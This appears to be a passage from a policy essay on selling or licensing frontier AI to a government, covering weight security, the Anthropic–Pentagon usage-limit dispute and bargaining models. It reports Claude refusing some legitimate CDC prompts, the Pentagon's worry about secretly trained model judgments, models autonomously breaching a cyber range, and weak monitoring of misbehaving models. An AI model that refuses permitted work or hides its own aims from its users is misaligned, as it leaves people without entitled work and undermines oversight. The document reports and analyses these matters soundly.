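Level 5 is the one that matters for premise 1, since a transformative system would presumably be a top priority for every capable state. RAND found that developers might not be able to defend against such a state without government help, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites this finding as a reason the private sector may not be able to manage alone. RAND also thought the necessary research might take five years.

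Jeffrey guessed in early 2024 that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. He thought commercial incentives might get some of them to level 4 but not to level 5, which he guessed would cost about a third of a company's budget. A company that paid this would fall behind competitors that didn't.

Developers reveal little about their security, partly because the details would help attackers. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 is one of the clearer statements. It was meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers, but explicitly excluded states that target the company in particular, which makes it roughly level 3. An outside review in October 2026 by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, gives some reason to be cautious about companies' descriptions. METR examined Anthropic's account of the risk that its own models would misbehave and, after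 seeing unpublished examples, came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving models rather than thieves, so the review is only indirect evidence about theft.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model's aims match its developer's). He said no incident had prompted the delay. This is some evidence against the view that competition will always stop a company from spending on security, though six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the five years RAND had in mind. The delay also suggests that one of the leading developers didn't think its security was good enough for its next model.

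### AI as a burglar

RAND's scale assumes that a serious attack needs many skilled people and a lot of money, and AI is making that assumption less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, hardened its most difficult simulated company network and left no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in preview in June, had never succeeded.

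The test was easier than a real theft. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, whereas a real developer would have staff watching for intruders. The models' safeguards were also off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Even so, if a few hundred dollars can buy a criminal group some of the work that used to take a spy service a hundred people, a developer at level 3 may no longer be safe from criminals.

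AI can attack a government's network just as well, so this alone isn't an argument for selling. In an earlier campaign, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against about 30 organizations, including government agencies (Fox Business, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*). The developer also has an advantage in defense because it can use its newest model to look for flaws in its own software before anyone else has the model. OpenAI's Codex Security agent found 10,561 high-severity problems in a month of scanning other projects' code, according to The Hacker News. A government whose classified network gets each new model months later would be defending the weights with worse tools. Early access would avoid this, but the government would then depend on the developer for the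 security it was supposed to provide.

### What a government adds, and how it has failed

A government can vet staff, guard buildings and prosecute leakers, as Aschenbrenner argued, but its most distinctive contribution is counterintelligence. A company can only look for intruders in its own offices and networks, whereas a government can spy on the foreign intelligence service that sends them and may learn of an operation before it starts. A government also has classified networks with no connection to the internet. Hacktron's route into OpenAI began at a public web forum and would not have reached the code if it had been on such a network.

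Each of these protections has failed before. The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a government AI program, had military guards, censored mail and strict rules about who could know what. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, came to its Los Alamos laboratory in 1944 with a British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on secrets. The Soviets tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, and Fuchs did not confess until the following January.

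The Manhattan Project's security worked against Germany and Japan, which seem to have learned nothing important about the bomb. Soviet spies got in because the Soviet Union was an ally with many sympathizers in the West, and because the United States shared the work with Britain. A government that buys an AI system may come under similar pressure to share it with allies, which would give access to people it had not vetted itself. The historian David Holloway thought that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two. If a rival would have developed the technology anyway, as the Soviet Union would have with fission, the harm from spying should be measured by the time it saved the rival.

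In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii who had passed a background check, copied secret files (1.5 million of them, according to a congressional committee) and gave many to journalists. The files revealed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, which a federal appeals court later ruled illegal. People still disagree about whether Snowden was a whistleblower or a traitor, but employees who think their government is misusing a system have a motive to leak that no background check removes. A government that used its AI for mass surveillance would give its own staff that motive, though they would probably leak documents about the system rather than its weights.

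The closest parallel to stolen weights is the NSA's loss of some of its most dangerous hacking tools, which were also files that worked for anyone who had a copy. Aschenbrenner wanted this same agency to test AI companies' defenses. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the tools, and the public still doesn't know how it got them. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which the US government blamed on North Korea, used one of the tools to spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. Russian military hackers used the same tool a month later in NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage.

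Vetting people also creates new secrets to steal. The 22 million security clearance files that China took from the US government included the applicants' debts, relationships and foreign contacts. CIA officers weren't in that database, but Jeffrey explains that their absence gave some of them away, since a supposed diplomat with no file was probably a spy. He also describes how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into some of the less secure companies working on the plane and using them to reach others. A government AI project would have a similar chain of suppliers for chips, cooling and software.

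It is hard to estimate a probability from these cases because they are all failures, and the secrets a government keeps get little publicity. The US government also holds vastly more secrets than any AI company and has been a target for much longer, so it would have more famous losses even if it guarded each secret better. The cases suggest that premise 2 is most likely to be true when a few hundred vetted people run one copy on an isolated network. That arrangement would probably be safer than a start-up, but a system that thousands of officials, contractors and allied staff use every day might not be. Most of what a government would want from transformative AI requires this wider access, so premise 2 is weaker than it seems if one imagines the system kept in isolation.

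### Guards without a purchase

Most of the protection a government adds doesn't depend on who owns the weights. The FBI can investigate a theft from a private company, and prosecutors convicted Ding without the government owning any part of Google. The NSA can warn a developer about a foreign operation. Similarly, many American nuclear power plants belong to private companies, but federal rules specify the kind of armed attack that the owner must be able to repel, and the owner employs the guards. Defense contractors also keep classified material in their own buildings under government rules and inspections, although the F-35 shows that this doesn't always work.

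Some government protections would be harder to extend to a private developer. The United States usually can't imprison people for revealing a company's secrets on the same terms as for revealing classified ones, so Congress might have to change the law, or the government might have to classify parts of the research. AI companies also employ many foreign citizens, who often can't get a clearance. A developer that accepted full government vetting could lose some of its best researchers, perhaps to a foreign competitor. An exclusive sale to the government wouldn't avoid this problem, because the government would need people who understand the system, and most of them work for the developer.

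Jeffrey favored a partnership between the state and the companies, because the companies have the AI expertise and the state has the money and the experience with spies. A subsidy, or a security rule for every leading developer, would directly address the worry that a careful company falls behind a careless one. Buying one company's system wouldn't, because that company's competitors would still have the same incentives. Government control alone doesn't make a project secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a government project that isn't cautious and secure enough could harm national security more than leaving things as they are, and it recommends that the project have a plan ready for the theft of its weights.

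### How long a lead lasts

Even perfect security protects a lead only until someone else builds an equivalent model. Among the leading American developers, that can take only weeks. On October 28, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Three weeks later, the index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A government that had paid for exclusive rights to the top-ranked model in October would have held the lead for less than a month.

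Chinese models and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) are further behind, but only by months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and a month later the model led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Although Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, the model scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor.

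These estimates could be too short for the systems a government would most want. They compare publicly available models and rely on benchmarks, and a distilled model may do well on benchmarks without being as good at unfamiliar work. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. A rival can't distill a model it can't query, so the real lead may be longer than the public one. The lead could also grow if the leader's AI begins to do most of its research. A longer lead would make theft much more harmful, because the thief would get a system it couldn't soon have built or imitated.

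If the lead over China is about seven months, though, a theft gives China the system at most about seven months early, and the decision rule counts only that early access as harm. Seven months might be enough to matter in a war, or to find and fix the flaws that the system could exploit. But a spy service that can't steal the system from the government could try the second-best developer, whose system is only a few weeks behind. An exclusive sale by one developer therefore protects the country much less than it protects that developer's weights, unless the government also secures the developer's closest competitors or buys their systems.

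## Licenses to governments and whether a developer's limits on use hold

A government that wants several developers' systems could probably license them all for less than it would cost to buy each one outright. A license may also suit a developer that wants to help its government but fears some of the things officials might do with the system. The developer would share the right to use the system but try to limit what it is used for, for example by allowing foreign intelligence work but not spying on the country's own citizens. Whether those limits work depends mostly on who holds the weights.

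### How a developer enforces a limit

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how such limits work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote it in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which can lead it to refuse a request. Separate safeguards look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy.

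Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a different version, Claude Gov, and Anthropic has much less control over it. A safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and the safeguard can't block anything. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a copy of the model after handing it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Lin called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it.

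| Way to enforce a limit | Hosted access | Weights on classified government computers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for forbidden uses as they happen | The developer sees nothing unless the government shares it |
| Refusals by the model | Training and separate safeguards can both stop a request | The training remains, but a government could undo it by fine-tuning |
| Cutting off service | Works at once | Doesn't affect the copy already delivered |
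| Withholding the next version | Possible | Possible |
| Going to court | The developer has its own records as evidence | The developer may have no evidence, and the government can ask a judge to keep secrets out of the case |

Enforcing limits through hosted access can also block work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But an army might not be able to wait for a supplier to fix a refusal, which is a legitimate reason for a government to want a version without these safeguards.

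Custody of the weights can determine whether an agency gains by breaking a limit on use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden use is worth 10 units to the agency and that losing the system would deprive it of 50. If the developer hosts the system, has an 80% chance of noticing the forbidden use and would then cut off service, the agency's expected loss is 0.8 × 50 = 40 units, so it does better to obey. If the weights are instead on a classified network, and the developer has only a 5% chance of finding out, it can respond only by withholding the next version. Even if that also deprived the agency of 50 units, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so the agency would do better to break the limit.

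Competition weakens the limit further. If a rival developer offers a nearly equal model, the agency might lose only 5 if it is cut off. Its expected loss under hosted access is then 0.8 × 5 = 4, so even a developer that watches every prompt can't deter the forbidden use. The developer can still stop the use on its own servers, but the agency will switch to the rival. This may be the usual situation, since leading American developers are often only weeks ahead of one another.

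These numbers are for an agency that cares only about what it stands to gain or lose. Real officials also obey contracts out of habit, on their lawyers' advice, or because they fear an inquiry. A limit that the developer can't enforce may still restrain officials, but only those who tend to respect such limits.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means weapons that choose and attack people without human involvement.

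In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He worried that it could also make mistakes in surveillance, where it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't have in mind when they wrote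 existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon had two complaints about how the limits worked in practice. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the later appeal, links this to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would leave the software running. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

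Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

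Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do commercial business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

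### Rulings under two different laws

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court on March 9. In the California case, Lin blocked the president's and Hegseth's orders on March 26 but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while it considered the appeal. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges didn't want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the two rulings together meant that Anthropic could still work with civilian agencies, and that defense contractors could use Claude for other customers but not in their work for the Pentagon.

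In her final ruling on August 27, Lin decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favor. By then the Pentagon had largely dropped its argument that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. It conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model (one whose workings nobody can fully inspect), but still said it couldn't trust Anthropic, citing the company's criticism in the press. Lin held that Hegseth and the president had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found Hegseth's actions inconsistent, because using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a threat.

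On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Its ruling differs from Lin's partly because the two laws define the risk differently. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which governed the appeal, covers the risk that any person will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny reports that they accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

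Katsas and Rao also answered Anthropic's point that it has no control over a model after delivery. They said that Anthropic decides through training how each new version behaves, and that the Pentagon can't use an old version forever, since its AI can't "remain trapped in amber". This is a fair description of a developer's power. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before using it, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the requests it might receive. The same is true of other developers' models, though, and Anthropic differed from its rivals mainly in having said openly which uses it wouldn't support.

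The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and had won its $200 million agreement in the meantime, so the judges concluded that Hegseth excluded the company because it refused a contract term. Lin reached the opposite conclusion by similar reasoning, since the usage limits had also existed for two years without trouble and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public. Neither argument is decisive, because neither the speech nor the limits were new. The Pentagon's own policy on contracts had changed. If the majority is right, the First Amendment protects a developer that argues against a use of its system but not one that refuses to license that use.

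On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary and that Congress's discussions point to a narrower meaning. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive branch. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude will stand unless the court reverses this ruling too.

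### A supplier's veto and a government's punishment

The Pentagon has a strong case on who should decide. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but citizens don't elect Anthropic's board. Even a limit that looks simple on paper would need interpreting during a war. Suppose a person approves an attack by a hundred drones but the drones pick their own targets. Somebody has to decide whether that is autonomous warfare, and if the supplier decides, it can veto an operation that may be legal and urgent. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to keep track of dozens of private policies.

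Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects when a supplier of essential technology keeps control over its lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. The Pentagon's lawyers also worried that even if Anthropic accepted every term, it could secretly train its own moral judgments into the next version. A buyer who can't inspect the model for this has to rely on the developer's good faith. At the hearing in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

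This is a good argument for refusing to buy Claude with limits attached, but a weaker one for what Hegseth did. Anthropic had offered to help with a switch to another supplier, so the Pentagon could have avoided the veto by ending the contract. Hegseth went much further on February 27, when he told contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic that had nothing to do with the military. More than a hundred business customers then contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The formal designation was narrower, and the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Hegseth was entitled to make a clean break because examining each contractor's use of Claude separately would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

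Anthropic's best argument is that if the government can treat a company as a security threat for insisting on a contract term, the next supplier can no longer safely walk away once it has started to negotiate. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made this point in her dissent, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deliberate, deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about openly stated license terms in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In October, 17 former US officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

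The Pentagon could be right to insist on unrestricted use from the suppliers it chooses and still be wrong to punish a supplier that declines. But even a complete victory for Anthropic would only let it refuse a license without being punished, and wouldn't make its limits on use hold. Lin never ordered the Pentagon to accept those limits, and the company didn't ask her to make the Pentagon keep using Claude.

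Anthropic couldn't enforce the limits, but they may still have restrained people, which could explain why the two sides fought so hard over them. Government lawyers read contracts, and a contractor that breaks its agreement with Anthropic can lose business or face a lawsuit. Written limits can therefore matter a good deal to a government that takes contracts seriously. They would not protect the developer from a government that doesn't, which is where it most needs protection.

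The D.C. Circuit's ruling also gives developers a reason to avoid limits they can enforce. On the majority's reading, a developer that can make its system decline a lawful military request may be "manipulating" the product. A technical limit is more useful to the developer than a contractual one because the government can't quietly ignore it, but it is also stronger evidence of a supply chain risk. A developer that wants to keep such a limit might do better to refuse the contract than to sign it and enforce the limit later.

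### Rival developers and the use of Mythos

Hegseth could do without Anthropic because other developers wanted the work. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about OpenAI's terms. But Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in every new AI contract, which suggests that any protection OpenAI obtained had to work within that language. Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with the Pentagon and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

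In September the Pentagon was set to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had therefore taken about seven months to replace a supplier it had praised in February. Withholding the next version, the developer's last means of enforcement, wouldn't have worked for long. A group of developers with the same two limits might have enforced them better, since the Pentagon would have had no other supplier. But the most willing seller would have gained the most by leaving the group, and competition law might forbid such an agreement.

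Mythos, a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public, strengthened the company's position. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before sharing the model with anyone outside the company. Amodei held talks with the White House on April 17 that the company described as productive. Lin cites press reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while another was removing its older ones.

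Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government could reply that an agency may use a product it distrusts if it needs the product badly and watches it closely. Either way, officials apparently became more willing to work with Anthropic when it had something its rivals couldn't yet match. A developer of transformative AI would have a much larger advantage of this kind, at least for a while. But the government would also have a stronger reason to use compulsion, which could lower the price as well as remove the developer's limits on use.

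### Who decides what is lawful

The question soon arose outside the military too. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, had agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. It suspended the company's models immediately after Trump's order. In March 2026 GSA drafted a standard AI clause that would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a system for any lawful government purpose. A new draft in June removed that license.

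A developer that hosts its system can easily cut off a customer, but under the irrevocable license in the March text, doing so might have broken its contract. The government would have gained much of the security of owning a copy, even though the developer kept the weights. The June draft removed that license. A developer would still need to read the rest of its contract carefully, since a duty to keep the service running could have much the same effect.

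The March license would also have bound the developer to later changes in what counts as lawful. A contract that allows any lawful use sets no limits beyond the law's own, so its protections change when the law does. If Congress repealed a restriction on surveillance, the developer would have to support uses that were illegal when it signed. With an ordinary license, it could at least leave when the contract ended.

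Spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or for weapons that work without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little. But Parnell called only the surveillance illegal, and a promise to use AI lawfully wouldn't protect a supplier if the Pentagon later decided it wanted the weapons.

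Even the ban on mass surveillance may cover less than it seems to. An agency might be allowed to buy records of people's movements, read their public posts and look up their property, all without a warrant. Few people worried about this when an analyst needed days to study one person. An AI system could combine the same records for everyone in the country, and each step might still be legal. Amodei was worried about this gap in the law. The Pentagon could answer that Congress should close it, and that a company shouldn't set surveillance law through its terms of service.

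Government lawyers also decide what is lawful long before any judge does, often in secret. For example, officials considered the NSA's bulk collection of phone records legal and ran it for years before a court ruled against it. A supplier that had agreed to any lawful use wouldn't have been allowed to know the program existed, and could have objected only by disputing the government's reading of the law.

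The most reliable way for a developer to keep a limit may therefore be to persuade lawmakers to adopt it. If Congress banned a use, "any lawful use" would exclude it, and the ban would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by switching to a more willing company. Judges and congressional committees could demand secret evidence that a supplier would never see. A ban is still far from a guarantee, because Congress could repeal it and officials could read it narrowly. It also works only in a country where the legislature and the courts can overrule the people running the system. If a government controls its own courts, a contract that limits it to "lawful" uses would give the developer no protection.

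## Agreeing a price with a buyer that can compel the sale

A developer that doesn't expect its limits on use to hold may prefer to sell outright and bargain over money instead. But unlike most customers, a government may be able to take the system if the talks fail. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Pentagon never carried out the threat, but such a threat can lower a price anyway.

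### The price with and without a threat

Each side has a fallback, which is what it can expect if the talks fail, and neither will accept a deal worse than that. If a deal would leave both better off, they still have to divide the gain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed that only one division meets a few reasonable conditions, such as treating the two sides alike when their positions are alike and leaving no gain unclaimed. That division maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If they can divide the gain freely in money, each side gets its fallback plus half the gain.

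In an invented example, exclusive control of a system is worth $900 billion to the government, and the system is worth $400 billion to the developer, a value already reduced by the risk of theft. If the government can't compel a sale and gets nothing when talks fail, the gain from a deal is $900 billion − $400 billion = $500 billion. With an equal split of that gain, the price is $400 billion + $250 billion = $650 billion.

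Now suppose that if talks fail, there is a 40% chance that the government takes the system and pays 300. The developer's fallback drops to 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 300 = 360, and the government's rises to 0.4 × (900 − 300) = 240. The gain from a deal is now 900 − 360 − 240 = 300, so the price is 360 + 150 = 510.

| If the talks fail | Developer's fallback | Government's fallback | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
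| No taking is possible | 400 | 0 | 650 |
| 40% chance of a taking at 300 | 360 | 240 | 510 |
| 40% chance of a taking at 400 | 400 | 200 | 550 |
| 40% chance of a taking at 650 | 500 | 100 | 650 |

The threat of a taking at 300 lowers the price by 140. Only 20 of that comes from the developer's worse fallback, and the other 120 from the government's better one. The government's better fallback is also why the threat of a taking at 400 still lowers the price. That payment would cover everything the system is worth to the developer, but the developer would lose its share of the extra value that the government gets. In this example, the price is a weighted average of the price without a threat and the payment in a taking (0.6 × 650 + 0.4 × 300 = 510), so each extra billion that the law would require for a taking adds 0.4 billion to the voluntary price.

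Theft risk also affects the price. If better security raised the system's private value from 400 to 600, the price without a threat would rise from 650 to 750. A developer that tells the government it can't protect its weights therefore usually weakens its own position. But if failed talks would leave the government 100 worse off than before, because a hostile state might steal the system, the price would rise from 650 to 700.

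The model assumes that both sides know all these numbers. In practice the developer can exaggerate what the system earns, and the government can pretend not to want it much. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when neither side knows how much the other values the item, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. So talks can fail even when both sides would gain from a deal, and the government might then compel the sale.

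In models where the two sides take turns making offers, the side that loses more by waiting gets a smaller share. A developer with data-center bills may be less able to wait than a government. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail in the financial markets. A developer close to such a failure would have a fallback far below 400.

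The government may also have other sellers. If buying a competitor's system would leave it 200 better off, the price falls to 550 even without the threat of a taking. An American developer probably can't move abroad to find another buyer. According to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the government would almost certainly notice the move and could freeze the company's assets.

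### Showing a secret before selling it

The government also needs to know what it is paying for. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a paradox in the sale of information. A buyer can't tell what a secret is worth without seeing it, but once it has seen the secret, it may not need to pay. A buyer that can't look may base its offer on what similar secrets have been worth, which is too low for an unusually good one.

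This is a serious problem for research secrets, since an official who learns how a developer trained its system could pass the method to a national laboratory. It is less serious for weights, because officials can try the system through hosted access. But a demonstration may also give the government a reason to take the system. Suppose that officials think the system is worth 600 and are not considering taking it, so the price is 500. A demonstration convinces them that it is worth 900 but also creates the 40% chance of a taking at 300. The price rises only to 510. If the chance of a taking were 50%, the price would fall to 475, which is less than the developer would have received without the demonstration.

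The Wright brothers faced a similar problem when they tried to sell the airplane, though they worried about copying rather than confiscation. Wilbur Wright (1905) explained in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that they had never intended to show the machine before reaching a definite understanding about its purchase. They stopped flying that October after friends who had watched them talked and a newspaper reported the flights. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, they offered a contract under which a government would owe nothing if the machine didn't do what they promised.

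The US War Department had reason to doubt the Wright brothers because it had already spent $50,000 on another inventor's failed airplane (*The First Military Airplane*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). It treated their offer as a request for development money. Like Arrow's buyer, it judged a secret by others of its kind. Wright (1905) called the reply a "flat turndown". The Wrights also wouldn't fly for the British without a signed contract, which the British refused to give until they had seen a flight.

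In December 1905 the representative of a French syndicate agreed to buy a machine from the Wright brothers for the French government for a million francs, or about $200,000. The syndicate put $5,000 in escrow, which a bank would hold until the parties met their terms. The brothers would receive three quarters of the price when they delivered a machine that had flown 50 kilometers, and the rest after teaching the French to use it for up to three more months. A French commission visited them in March 1906 and asked to see a flight. The brothers refused, but they introduced eyewitnesses and showed photographs, and the commission recommended the purchase. By then a crisis with Germany over Morocco had passed, and the French government no longer wanted to spend so much. When it asked for another year's exclusive option and a flight at 600 feet, the brothers refused and the talks ended.

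The brothers had largely solved Arrow's problem, since the commission believed them without seeing the machine fly, but they couldn't make France want the machine after the crisis. Wright (1908) thought every negotiation would probably have ended the same way at half or even a quarter of the price. A month after he wrote this, the US Army accepted the brothers' bid of $25,000 for one airplane, which they had to demonstrate to its officers. That was an eighth of the French price, but that had also covered technical secrets and a three-month head start over other countries.

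The Wrights also cared about who bought their machine. In December 1905 Wright was reluctant to let one government have the secret because he could not know how it would use it. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1906), Chanute agreed that an airplane might deter an attack on a peaceful country but might also help its owner attack its neighbors. The bargaining model leaves out this kind of objection, which could lead a developer to refuse even 650.

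The Wright brothers avoided the choice by keeping the right to sell to other governments. They even welcomed a French captain's success with his own machine because, as Wright told Chanute, they expected the rest of Europe to come to them at once. A developer of transformative AI could hardly do the same, since its government would probably stop it from selling to rival governments.

### Tests, staged payments and outside judges

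A developer could copy the Wrights' contract by agreeing on terms before a test, and the government would owe nothing if the system failed. The developer could run the test on its own computers, using problems that government specialists had kept secret until then. Officials would see what the system can do without getting the weights, and a short test would give them too few answers to train a copy of it.

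An outside evaluator could run the test and give the government only the scores. The UK AI Security Institute already tests how well companies' models can carry out cyberattacks, without owning the models, although a seller might want an evaluator independent of any government. But no test of the system's abilities can show that the developer deleted its other copies, or that a spy service doesn't already have one.

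Staged payment helps more with this. The government might pay 350 of the 510 on delivery and the rest over five years, as long as no other copy appears. The developer would have a reason to delete its copies properly, but it would also have to trust the government to pay after it had lost most of its bargaining power. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. British officials kept changing the conditions for his reward, and he got it only after decades of struggle and the king's intervention. Escrow with a neutral bank would help, but probably not if the bank is in the buyer's country and the government is willing to change the law.

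Stephenson and colleagues would replace some of this trust with secure hardware. Each side instructs an AI agent inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that outsiders can't read. The seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain. If they agree, the program releases the secret and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes everything. The agents follow Nash's rule. If the seller could get a fraction *a* of the secret's value on its own, it receives (1 + *a*)/2 of that value. In the example, *a* is 400/900 and the price is again 650.

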